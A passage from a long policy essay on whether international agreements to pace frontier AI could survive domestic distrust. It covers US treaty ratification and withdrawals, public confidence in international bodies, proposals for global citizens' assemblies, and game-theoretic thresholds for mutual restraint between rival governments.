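Bush and Obama concluded about 95 percent of their international agreements as executive agreements, according to an earlier study by Peake cited in Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022). Yet the number of executive agreements has also fallen, from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Bradley and colleagues argue that nonbinding deals are replacing both treaties and executive agreements. They assembled more than 3,000 American examples, some obtained only through freedom of information requests. When Congress asked in 2015 why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

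The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 belong to this informal kind of diplomacy. A cap on training runs would be harder to arrange that way. A president cannot order private companies to stop lawful work just because he promised a foreign leader that they would, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. That would usually take 60 Senate votes to end debate, fewer than the 67 needed for a treaty.

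Agreements that are easy to make are usually easy to undo. In Roll Call's report, Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, warned that non-treaty agreements were "very likely to vanish with the election of a new president". Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested whether treaties last longer by following American agreements through the government's official list of treaties in force. In any given year, a treaty was less likely to drop off the list than a congressional-executive agreement. He thinks this is because winning over the Senate takes effort and favours, and only a president who means to keep the agreement would go to that trouble.

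Koremenos (2019) notes in a reply that Nyarko uses an agreement's lifespan as a proxy for its durability. An agreement can stay listed as in force for years while both sides ignore it. Presidents may also reserve the treaty process for matters on which Republicans and Democrats already agree, in which case the agreement would have lasted anyway. Senate consent only loosely constrains later presidents. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, although no more than five senators had voted against either. By the time of the INF withdrawal, 73 percent of Republicans supported it and 74 percent of Democrats opposed it, according to Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*.

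### Ratification in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government can ratify treaties much more easily. It lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and if neither House objects, it can ratify without a vote. The House of Commons can block a treaty by voting against it, but a government with a majority rarely has to worry about that. The House of Lords can only make the government explain itself. If the treaty requires a change in domestic law, Parliament must pass a law, but a majority party normally gets its way there too. A British prime minister's win-set is therefore roughly whatever the governing party's MPs will tolerate, regardless of what the public thinks of the government.

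In the European Union, ministers from the member states approve most agreements by a qualified majority, which means at least 55 percent of the states with at least 65 percent of the population. The European Parliament must also consent to most important agreements, and it sometimes refuses. In 2012 it rejected an agreement on counterfeit goods and online piracy by 478 votes to 39, after large street protests.

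EU ratification takes much longer when an agreement covers matters that member states control, because each of them must also ratify it. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada for roughly two weeks. Most of that agreement took effect provisionally the following year, while national parliaments were still considering it. An AI treaty about commercial models might need only the EU's approval, since the AI Act already sets common rules. One that covered military systems or intelligence agencies would probably need ratification by all 27 states, because national security remains their responsibility.

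Distrust is therefore much more likely to block a treaty in some places than in others. In the United Kingdom, opponents have to divide the governing party. In the European Union, they may need to win over only one parliament among many, and in the United States they need 34 senators.

### From distrust to withdrawal

A ratified agreement also has to survive later elections. According to the argument from distrust, people who have lost faith in mainstream politicians vote for populists, who claim to defend ordinary people against a corrupt elite, and populists in office then withdraw from international agreements.

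Surveys in many Western countries support the first step, finding that people with little political trust are more likely than others to vote for populist parties. Supporting these parties may also cause some of the distrust, because populists tell their supporters that the system is rigged. The United Kingdom's departure from the EU is the best European example of the whole sequence. The Leave campaign attacked the political establishment and won 52 percent of the vote in 2016, and the country left in January 2020.

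The second step is much weaker. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses news reports to count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. The rate has not risen in recent years. Governments have carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left eventually rejoined.

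In these data, countries are more likely to withdraw when their preferred policies have moved away from those of other members or when their power is declining. Neither populism nor nationalism systematically predicts withdrawal, and many populist and nationalist governments never withdraw. A declining country has reason to force a renegotiation while it still has some leverage. On this account, withdrawal is usually a bargaining move. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the departure before it took effect.

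Critics have objected that the pair's earlier work measured nationalism partly from party platforms, which can miss a leader who is more nationalist than his party. The pair replied that they were studying states, because parliaments and notice periods often stop a leader from acting on his own. That defence is reasonable for an average across 198 countries, but weaker for a country where one person can withdraw from an agreement by signing a memorandum.

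Their dataset also covers only formal organisations with at least three member states and a secretariat. It would include an international AI inspectorate but not a bilateral limit between Washington and Beijing, and it excludes the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal. Populist governments can also do a good deal of harm without leaving an international institution. *Beyond Exit* (2024) distinguishes four ways in which they disengage. The United States, for instance, has stayed in the World Trade Organization while blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body.

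#### A direct test of trust

Bang-Jensen's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, provides the most direct evidence on trust and treaty exit. It identifies more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. In a principled exit, a state leaves because it rejects what the treaty stands for. For example, many countries with strong women's rights left old labour conventions that barred women from certain jobs in the name of protecting them. In a pragmatic exit, a state leaves because it has broken the rules, or intends to, and wants to avoid the consequences.

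Bang-Jensen compared treaty exits with Eurobarometer figures on political trust from 1999 to 2019. States with high trust were less likely to make pragmatic exits and more likely to make principled ones. The countries most prone to leaving treaties include Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are not known for undermining cooperation.

This is some of the best support for the argument from distrust. A government that left an AI treaty to train a forbidden model would be making a pragmatic exit, the kind associated with low trust. But the trust data cover only European states, not the United States or China, and the correlation across states could reflect their wealth or the quality of their courts. Bang-Jensen also found that states were more likely to leave treaties that were precise or gave authority to an international body, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic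 link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal. Because the first project counts treaties and the second counts memberships in organisations, it remains unclear whether states would be more likely to leave an AI treaty if it had inspectors.

#### What voters think of leaving

Shortly before the 2020 election, 65 percent of Americans surveyed preferred to stay in international organisations that sometimes fall short, and 35 percent preferred to leave (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024, *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*). The survey then asked people to choose between imaginary presidential candidates. Supporting withdrawal gained a candidate about five points among Republicans but lost six to ten among Democrats and four or five among independents.

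A Republican seeking the party's nomination therefore has a reason to promise withdrawal, even though most Americans would rather stay. In separate experiments, hearing that withdrawal served the national interest raised support for it, mainly among independents. These results are broken down by party, not by trust, so they cannot show whether distrust makes withdrawal attractive.

### American exits since 2018

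The United States has withdrawn from international organisations more often than any other country since 1945. Its recent record is the main reason a foreign government might doubt an American promise on AI.

| Agreement or body | How the United States joined | What later presidents did |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama agreed to it in July 2015 without a Senate vote | Trump left in May 2018 |
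| Paris Agreement | Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote | Trump left in November 2020, Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Congress approved membership in 1948 | Trump gave notice in July 2020, Biden cancelled it in January 2021, and Trump left in January 2026 |
| UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency | Congress approved membership in 1946 | Ronald Reagan left in 1984, Bush returned in 2003, Trump left in 2018, Biden returned in 2023, and a further exit takes effect on 31 December 2026 |
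| UN climate convention | The Senate approved it in 1992 | Trump ordered withdrawal in January 2026 |

Trump's order to leave the climate convention, issued on 7 January 2026, covered 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that the list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Trump included that panel even though it reviews scientific evidence and does not give orders to anyone.

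The number 66 makes the withdrawal look larger than it was. Most of the bodies were funds, forums or programmes, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out, and some, such as the UN University, have no member states. Only a handful, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, were among the roughly 90 formal organisations to which the United States belongs. Trump did not leave the UN itself, where the United States has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the largest vote. The United States would probably be less likely to leave an AI body that gave it similar influence, although other members might resent that.

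A change of party in the White House explains the recent reversals better than public trust does, as it does for American policy on AI. This partisan pattern is fairly new, since Democratic administrations left formal international organisations seven times between 1945 and 2022 and Republican ones six times.

Congress may also make it harder to rejoin an agreement. In January 2026, a group of Republican senators introduced a bill that would require Senate consent before the United States could enter or re-enter any international climate agreement, according to AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026). Under a similar law on AI, one president could leave an agreement without Senate approval, but the next would need 67 Senate votes to rejoin it.

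### What an uncertain future does to a promise

Suppose that each time the government changes, there is a 25 percent chance that the new government will leave an agreement. The agreement then has a 75 percent chance of surviving one change, about a 56 percent chance of surviving two, and about a 42 percent chance (0.75³) of surviving three. The US presidency changed party three times between January 2017 and January 2025.

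The 25 percent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The agreement survives three changes 73 percent of the time if the risk at each is 10 percent, but only about 13 percent of the time if the risk is 50 percent. The real risk also varies from one change to the next. If only the party that opposed the agreement would ever leave, most of the danger comes the first time that party takes office. An agreement that survives that first time has probably won some acceptance.

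The calculation also leaves out that countries often return. This is less reassuring for AI than for culture or health. The United States could rejoin UNESCO after five years and carry on much as before, but a country that left an AI treaty for five years could build the systems the treaty was meant to delay. Still, supporters of pacing want time for safety research, so for them a limit that lasted one presidential term could be well worth having, even if nobody expected it to last 20 years.

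Other countries do react when a state leaves a treaty. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, compared how often countries ratified multilateral treaties with a state before and after it withdrew from one. The remaining members ratified 7 to 8 percent fewer treaties with the departing state afterwards, while countries outside the treaty did not react. China was one of the remaining members when the United States left the Iran deal, the Paris Agreement and the WHO. Still, a fall of 7 to 8 percent is far from a refusal to deal with Washington.

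*Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018), a theoretical study, shows that the threat of a change of government at an election sometimes makes a deal more likely and sometimes prevents it. An agreement made before an election becomes the starting point for any later renegotiation, so a foreign government that fears a tougher successor may prefer to settle with the present leader.

### Whether democracies keep their word

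Many political scientists have concluded that democracies are unusually reliable partners despite their elections. In *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996), Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances. Charles Lipson, in *Reliable Partners* (2003), attributes democracies' reliability to their openness, because foreign governments can read a democracy's newspapers, follow its debates and judge in advance what it is likely to do. Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that involving a legislature early makes a promise more believable, because the people who could later obstruct it have already given their views.

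In 2009, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that alliances were at greater risk when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the previous one had, but mainly in non-democracies. In a democracy, courts, officials and opposition parties limit how far a new leader can change course.

Most of this research concerns alliances, and much of it covers a period when American parties broadly agreed on foreign policy. The record since 2018 suggests that the advantage has weakened in the United States, at least for agreements the Senate never approved. But a democracy usually leaves an agreement publicly and with notice, which gives its partners more time to respond than if it stayed and cheated. The Bonn bargain is a more encouraging precedent, because Carter kept his promise to act on oil prices more than six months after Germany and Japan had carried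 out their parts, when he already had what he wanted.

Governments can also make an agreement slow or difficult to leave. The Paris Agreement prevented any country from leaving before 4 November 2020, the day after that year's US presidential election, and the first US absence lasted only 107 days. Leaving the WHO required a year's notice, so Biden had time to cancel the notice Trump gave in July 2020. Notice periods protected neither membership when Trump ordered both withdrawals on his first day in office in 2025, because they would end well before his term did.

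Domestic law can also make it harder to leave an agreement. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court. Trade restrictions can also make leaving expensive. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that left would have lost customers and suppliers. An AI agreement could similarly reserve advanced chips for members, although this would deter the United States less than other countries because American companies design most of those chips.

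Every such device makes the agreement harder to join. Senators who would accept a treaty that the country could leave at six months' notice might reject one that bound it for five years, particularly when nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. Most nuclear arms treaties let a state leave at three or six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Negotiators on frontier AI would probably face demands for the same clause, and a rival's sudden breakthrough is the sort of event a government would cite to invoke it.

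## Giving authority over AI to an international body

Delegating authority to an international body means that the public must accept decisions nobody has made yet, whereas people can judge an agreement between two leaders to set up a hotline by looking at its terms. If a treaty created an agency that could lower the limit on training runs whenever it judged that models had become more dangerous, voters who supported the treaty in its first year could not know what the limit would be in its fifth. The officials setting the limit would mostly be foreigners whom those voters could not remove, and some of their evidence would probably be secret.

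To accept an international body's authority over AI, people need to believe that it will be fair and competent even when it decides against them. Political scientists call this belief legitimacy. *Legitimacy Politics*, by Dellmuth and Tallberg, defines it as the belief that an institution exercises authority appropriately.

How much legitimacy an agency needs depends on its powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where five governments have a veto. Robert Trager of Oxford University has proposed an AI body that would set standards and check whether governments enforced them, but would leave each state to police companies. An agency that could shut down a data centre on its own authority would need far more public confidence than either of these.

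### Whether distrust at home extends abroad

In surveys, people who distrust their own government tend to distrust international bodies too, so there is little evidence that they would welcome an outside inspector. In late 2014 and early 2015, Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg asked 1,938 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate their confidence in their own government and in international bodies, including the UN and the World Trade Organization, from 0 to 10. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.51, which is strong for a survey of opinions. Americans had the least confidence in both.

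Dellmuth and Tallberg argue that confidence in national government and confidence in international bodies are linked because both come partly from social trust. A person who expects strangers to behave decently finds it easier to believe in any shared institution, whether in Washington or Geneva. The usual explanation is that people know little about international bodies and judge them by their own government. If so, the link should be strongest among people who pay little attention to politics, but Dellmuth and Tallberg found no such difference.

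The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when political trust falls. If people judge the UN by their own government, each scandal at home also lowers trust in the UN. If trust in both depends on social trust, confidence in a government can collapse without reducing confidence in the UN. The evidence for social trust is uneven. Social trust explained much of the link in Germany and the United States but almost none in the United Kingdom, and a single round of interviews cannot prove causation.

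Jordi Muñoz, Mariano Torcal and Eduard Bonet found in European surveys from 2004 to 2008 that people who trusted their national parliament were more likely to trust the European Parliament. But countries with well-regarded national institutions trusted the European Parliament less overall. Outside authority may be more attractive where almost everyone thinks national institutions are bad.

### Confidence in the UN, and cooperation at a cost

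*Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) found no general long-term decline in the legitimacy of international organisations among citizens. More recently, trust in the UN fell in 23 of 27 countries between 2021 and 2024, according to Edelman figures in the World Economic Forum's *What's in store for the future of multilateralism?* The number of countries doesn't show how far trust fell, and the comparison again starts in the pandemic year of 2021, but a fall in so many countries over the same period is unlikely to be chance.

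The same article reports a 2025 Rockefeller Foundation survey that comes closer to the question a treaty would raise. Across 34 countries, 55 percent of people supported international cooperation even if it compromised national interests. Support was 52 percent in Canada, 50 percent in New Zealand, 49 percent in France and 34 percent in Japan. Overall, only 43 percent thought such cooperation served their personal interests.

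Canadians are more than twice as likely as the French to trust their national government, yet support for costly cooperation differed by just three points between the two countries. If distrust of national government were the main obstacle, support should be much lower in France than in Canada, though two countries are too few to settle the matter.

Negotiators may also overestimate how popular an international agency would be, because people like them have more confidence in such bodies than the public does. Between 2017 and 2019, Dellmuth and Tallberg, with Jan Aart Scholte and Soetkin Verhaegen, compared the confidence of 599 leading figures in politics, government, business, the media, research and civil society with that of citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. On a scale from 0 (no confidence at all) to 3 (a great deal), the leading figures averaged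 1.8 across six international organisations and citizens averaged 1.4. The gap was widest for the UN, at 0.6. It was also wider for government officials, who draft treaties, than for any other group of leading figures.

Elites also had more confidence in national governments, by the same 0.4 points on average. So the gap probably reflects trust in institutions generally more than enthusiasm for world government. The Philippines was the exception, with citizens slightly more confident than elites. Elites could not be sampled randomly, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

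### Politicians who trusted first

Politicians usually design international bodies, so their trust may matter more than that of voters. In *Trust in International Cooperation*, Rathbun argues that trust comes before institutions, whereas political scientists often assume that states create institutions because they distrust one another, and that trust follows once the institutions work. By trust he means a general belief that others are trustworthy, which some politicians have and others lack. A trusting politician expects other states to return a favour eventually and will accept a commitment without firm guarantees, while a distrustful one in the same situation expects other states to take advantage.

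Rathbun's main evidence is the American debate over the League of Nations, the UN and NATO, in which Democrats supported binding commitments among many states more than Republicans did. He links this to psychological research finding that liberals generally trust other people more. The US Senate refused to join the League in 1919 and again in 1920, when the treaty fell seven votes short, but it approved the UN Charter in 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

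Party rivalry could explain some of this without any difference in trust. The League was the project of a Democratic president, Woodrow Wilson, whom many Republican senators disliked. Democratic and Republican administrations also left international organisations almost equally often between 1945 and 2022. If Rathbun is right, though, polls about trust in Washington measure the wrong thing. A distrustful public would block an AI agency mainly by electing distrustful leaders, and a trusting president could still found one.

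### Whom Americans would put in charge of AI

General questions about the UN may be a poor guide to what people want for AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked about AI directly in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. Asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78 percent chose 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent chose 10.

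They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could choose among six arrangements:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight at all

Respondents could also answer "none of the above", and more people chose that than any single arrangement. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Yet 72 percent of the sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high.

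Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that the respondent trusts nobody on the list. The difference is crucial to the argument from distrust, because people without an opinion might accept an agency once someone explains it, while people who distrust every candidate might reject all of them.

The odds of choosing an arrangement instead of "none of the above" also varied with people's attitudes. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring raised the estimated odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent and the US government by about 12 percent, so people who most want oversight lean towards an international form of it. Each extra point of concern about China raised the estimated odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent but made no clear difference to the odds of choosing a multinational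 partnership.

The odds of choosing a multinational partnership were more than twice as high among people in households with incomes above $50,000 as among those in the poorest households. This resembles the gap between elites and citizens. The attitudes analyzed did not include trust in government.

The question's wording limits how far these results apply to a treaty. Running AI systems is a different job from inspecting other people's, and "partnership" suggests that the United States would join willingly and have a say in decisions. Fewer people might have chosen the option if it had described an agency that could overrule Congress. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, which is probably the safer summary of their views.

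People who trust international institutions do not always want to restrain AI, either. *Beyond Killer Robots* surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The paper predicted that people with little faith in international rules would be the keenest on military AI, because a lawless world gives a country more reason to arm.

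They found the opposite. Each extra point of confidence in the international order was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, holding other attitudes constant. The difference between the least and the most confident people is small, about 0.6 points. Perhaps people who trust international institutions also trust their own armed forces to use AI responsibly. Some people may also agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which would help to explain why those who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use.

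Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that rebuilding trust in the UN would by itself create demand for limits on AI. The exception was weapons that kill without human control, which people in every country liked least.

### The case against a world authority

Many opponents of an international AI agency think people are right to distrust a body powerful enough to stop AI projects anywhere on Earth, so they do not see this distrust as a problem to overcome.

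Such an agency would first have to find the projects, so it would need to know where the world's advanced chips are and what their owners do with them. It would then need a way to force a government or company to stop, such as cutting off its supply of chips or seizing its equipment. Whoever controlled the agency could exempt their friends from the restrictions they imposed on rivals. A person can flee an oppressive country, and other countries can oppose it, but nobody could escape or outcompete an authority that covered the whole world. The agency would also have no obvious date to give up its powers, because the knowledge of how to build dangerous AI would not disappear.

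Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, makes this argument in religious terms. In an interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in June 2025, he said that people's usual answer to nuclear war, engineered diseases and dangerous AI was a world government. To stop people from programming a dangerous AI, that government would have to watch every computer. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising safety from it. He considers such a government a greater danger than the disasters it is supposed to prevent, and he also fears a world so afraid of technology would stagnate. Douthat pointed out that a world tyrant would find the surveillance and military technology Thiel has funded very useful.

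The argument does not depend on the theology or on Thiel's investments. Powerful states have misused international inspectors before. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, after disputes over, among other things, his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty. Both are examples of capture by one powerful member. It is hard to find an example of an inspectorate turning into a tyranny.

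The US government objects on different grounds. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that he wanted to rely on sovereign nations instead of what he called bureaucratic management. He later rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. According to an article in Persuasion, the same administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both. The administration is evidently willing to shut down a frontier model itself, so it is defending national power rather than freedom from government.

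### Enforcement without a world government

That article is by Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep advanced AI under human control. He wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with each member state enforcing the ban on its own territory rather than a world authority doing so. If anyone outside the member states tried to build superintelligence, the members would respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, all of which governments already use against one another.

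Miotti also thinks that monitoring could concentrate on a few large facilities. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that TSMC needs. Large AI data centres use as much power as small cities. As a demonstration, the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Inspectors who monitor chip factories and data centres do not need to monitor what individuals type on their computers.

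Miotti disagrees more deeply with Thiel about what happens if nobody acts. He argues that a superintelligent system could overpower any state's security forces, so refusing to build strong institutions would not keep power dispersed. Anyone who accepts that premise has to weigh the risk of tyranny by officials against the risk that humans lose control altogether. People who think superintelligence is far off or easy to control have much less reason to risk tyranny.

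Miotti's plan reduces the danger of an oppressive agency but leaves the danger of capture. If members punish violations themselves, the countries that control the chip supply will largely decide who has committed one. China would have good reason to see that as American control.

Miotti also gives the objectors an argument when he warns that within a few years better algorithms and hardware could make superintelligence so cheap to build that monitoring becomes impossible. He concludes that governments must act before then, but a ban signed tomorrow would still be in force when that happened. Its members would then have to let it lapse, slow the spread of better chips and algorithms, or monitor much smaller computers, as Thiel says such plans end up doing. The nuclear comparison is less reassuring here than Miotti suggests, because small laboratories still can't enrich uranium.

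The objection therefore applies most to a permanent ban, and least to an agency that inspects large data centres for a fixed term and leaves punishment to states. Supporters of pacing could answer it by accepting an expiry date, which supporters of a permanent ban cannot do.

### An assembly of randomly chosen citizens

Another response to the fear of capture is to let ordinary people decide instead of governments and companies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed in September 2026 that a global citizens' assembly should set the pace of frontier AI. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

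Landemore and Tang start from the idea that companies and countries would rather slow down together than race, but will hold back only if they believe the others will too. That requires evidence that rivals are keeping to the agreed pace, from a source every side trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators examine their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators engaged by the companies, applying limits the companies wrote, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They suggest that an assembly of people with no stake in the race might provide that reassurance.

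Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for choosing the members of such bodies at random. This makes capture harder, because nobody can campaign for a seat and companies don't know in advance whom to lobby. But if 100 seats matched the world's population, about 17 would go to people from China, about 18 to people from India and only four to Americans, although the United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity. The Chinese members would return after serving to a country whose government punishes dissent, so the US government could reasonably doubt their independence.

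The fullest plan for reaching such an assembly is by Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026. It has three stages:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The answers produce a draft set of principles within months.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and revise it.
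3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve, change or replace the earlier text. The UN would convene it.

Parts of this proposal have precedents. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries together online to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and in 2025 Anthropic had an AI interview almost 81,000 users in one week. But in the first stage, the companies whose speed is in question would run the consultation. Landemore concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers often express more extreme values than the public in any of the countries surveyed. She expects the later stages to correct the first.

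The forum post *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved properly, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. If so, an assembly could decide in advance what evidence should trigger a slowdown, but experts would have to establish whether a particular model had met that test. Rival governments would then have to trust the experts as much as the citizens.

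#### Whether assemblies raise trust

DemocracyNext's *New Paper* reports that organisers have held more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events. It cites growing evidence that assemblies build trust and reduce polarisation, but also describes them as slow, expensive and hard to scale. This assessment is more cautious than many campaigners' claims, although DemocracyNext promotes assemblies and so has an interest in presenting them favourably.

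People who spend several weekends in an assembly, questioning experts and arguing politely with strangers, may well come away more trusting. But a global assembly of 1,000 people would include only about one person in eight million, and everyone else would have to trust a process they had only heard about.

How governments respond to an assembly's recommendations also matters. In Ireland, an assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members rated his government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. If leaders ignore an assembly's advice, people could end up more cynical than before.

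#### Why states might ignore it

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. That is slow for an assembly meant to set the pace of AI development. She also wants penalties for refusal, including exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable access to chips. These might sway a small country but would have little effect on the United States, and only governments could impose them.

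*AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China slowed down when the people who build AI called for pacing, and that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. A UN assembly would face a further disadvantage with the United States, which voted against even the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Progress has also been slow. Landemore backed an earlier plan to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit in September 2024. Six months later, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were still setting it up and that it would deal with climate change first. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI has a more modest aim. In July 2026 it published recommendations for including citizens' deliberation in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments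 would risk little by including citizens, because the Dialogue cannot bind anyone.

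## Agreements between governments that do not trust each other

Landemore and Tang describe what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used it in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) to explain the Cold War. In his account, a government can cooperate with a rival it dislikes and whose values it doesn't share, as long as it thinks it likely enough that the rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

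### How much confidence is enough

Suppose each government must decide whether to restrain its AI developers without knowing what the other will do. Four letters stand for what each outcome is worth to it:

- R: both governments restrain their developers
- T: only the other government does
- P: neither does
- S: it restrains its own developers while the other races

In an assurance game R is higher than T, and P is higher than S. If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains, then restraint is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S on average, and racing is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Restraint pays if

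*p* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4 (R), racing while its rival holds back at 3 (T), a race between both at 2 (P), and holding back while its rival races at 0 (S). If the rival races, the government loses 2 by holding back (P − S). If the rival holds back, the government gains 1 by doing the same (R − T). It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds.

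Early detection lowers the threshold by reducing the harm of being cheated. A government that discovers a breach within weeks can restart its own programme before it falls far behind. If that raises S to 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 33 percent. Penalties also lower the threshold, because they reduce what a government can gain by cheating.

| Situation | T | S | Confidence needed (percent) |
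|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0 | 67 |
| Early detection | 3 | 1.5 | 33 |
| Penalties for cheating | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 20 |

The payoffs are invented, but they show how an agreement can become possible without more trust. A government that thought its rival 50 percent likely to comply would race in the starting case but hold back once it could detect violations early.

The same reasoning weakens the last step in the argument from distrust, which is that foreign governments will not believe a country whose voters may soon elect someone else. In the earlier example, an American promise had a 56 percent chance of surviving two changes of government, which is below a threshold of 67 percent but well above one of 33 percent.

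All this assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, describes a prisoner's dilemma in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*. In that game, each side gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, so it would race even if it were certain that the other would not. Yet Lee explains the race mainly by each side's fear that the other will not slow down, which fits an assurance game just as well. He also thinks the Chinese government has its own reason to want controls, since an AI system that hacked state institutions would threaten the social stability that the government values.

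Some laws suggest that governments share at least a fear of accidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that California, New York and China all require companies to report serious AI incidents. But a government that wants these reports may still want to win the AI race. The Trump administration talks as if American dominance would be the best outcome, and if it believes that, verification alone will not persuade it to hold back.

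Penalties might help, since cutting T, the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates, from 5 to 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a public agreement that anyone who breaks a limit should lose more than they gained by it. He hopes that a future superintelligent AI would carry out the punishment, but this would be hard to rely on because the limit is supposed to prevent such an AI from being built.

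### Less time to respond

Early detection helps only if there is still time to act on it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled how that time changes during a pause. In Gan's scenario, one country is six months ahead of the other when both stop improving their most capable models, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A country that cheats in the second year can therefore catch up much faster than one that cheats in the first month.

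At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months. The shorter the time to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, but doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning.

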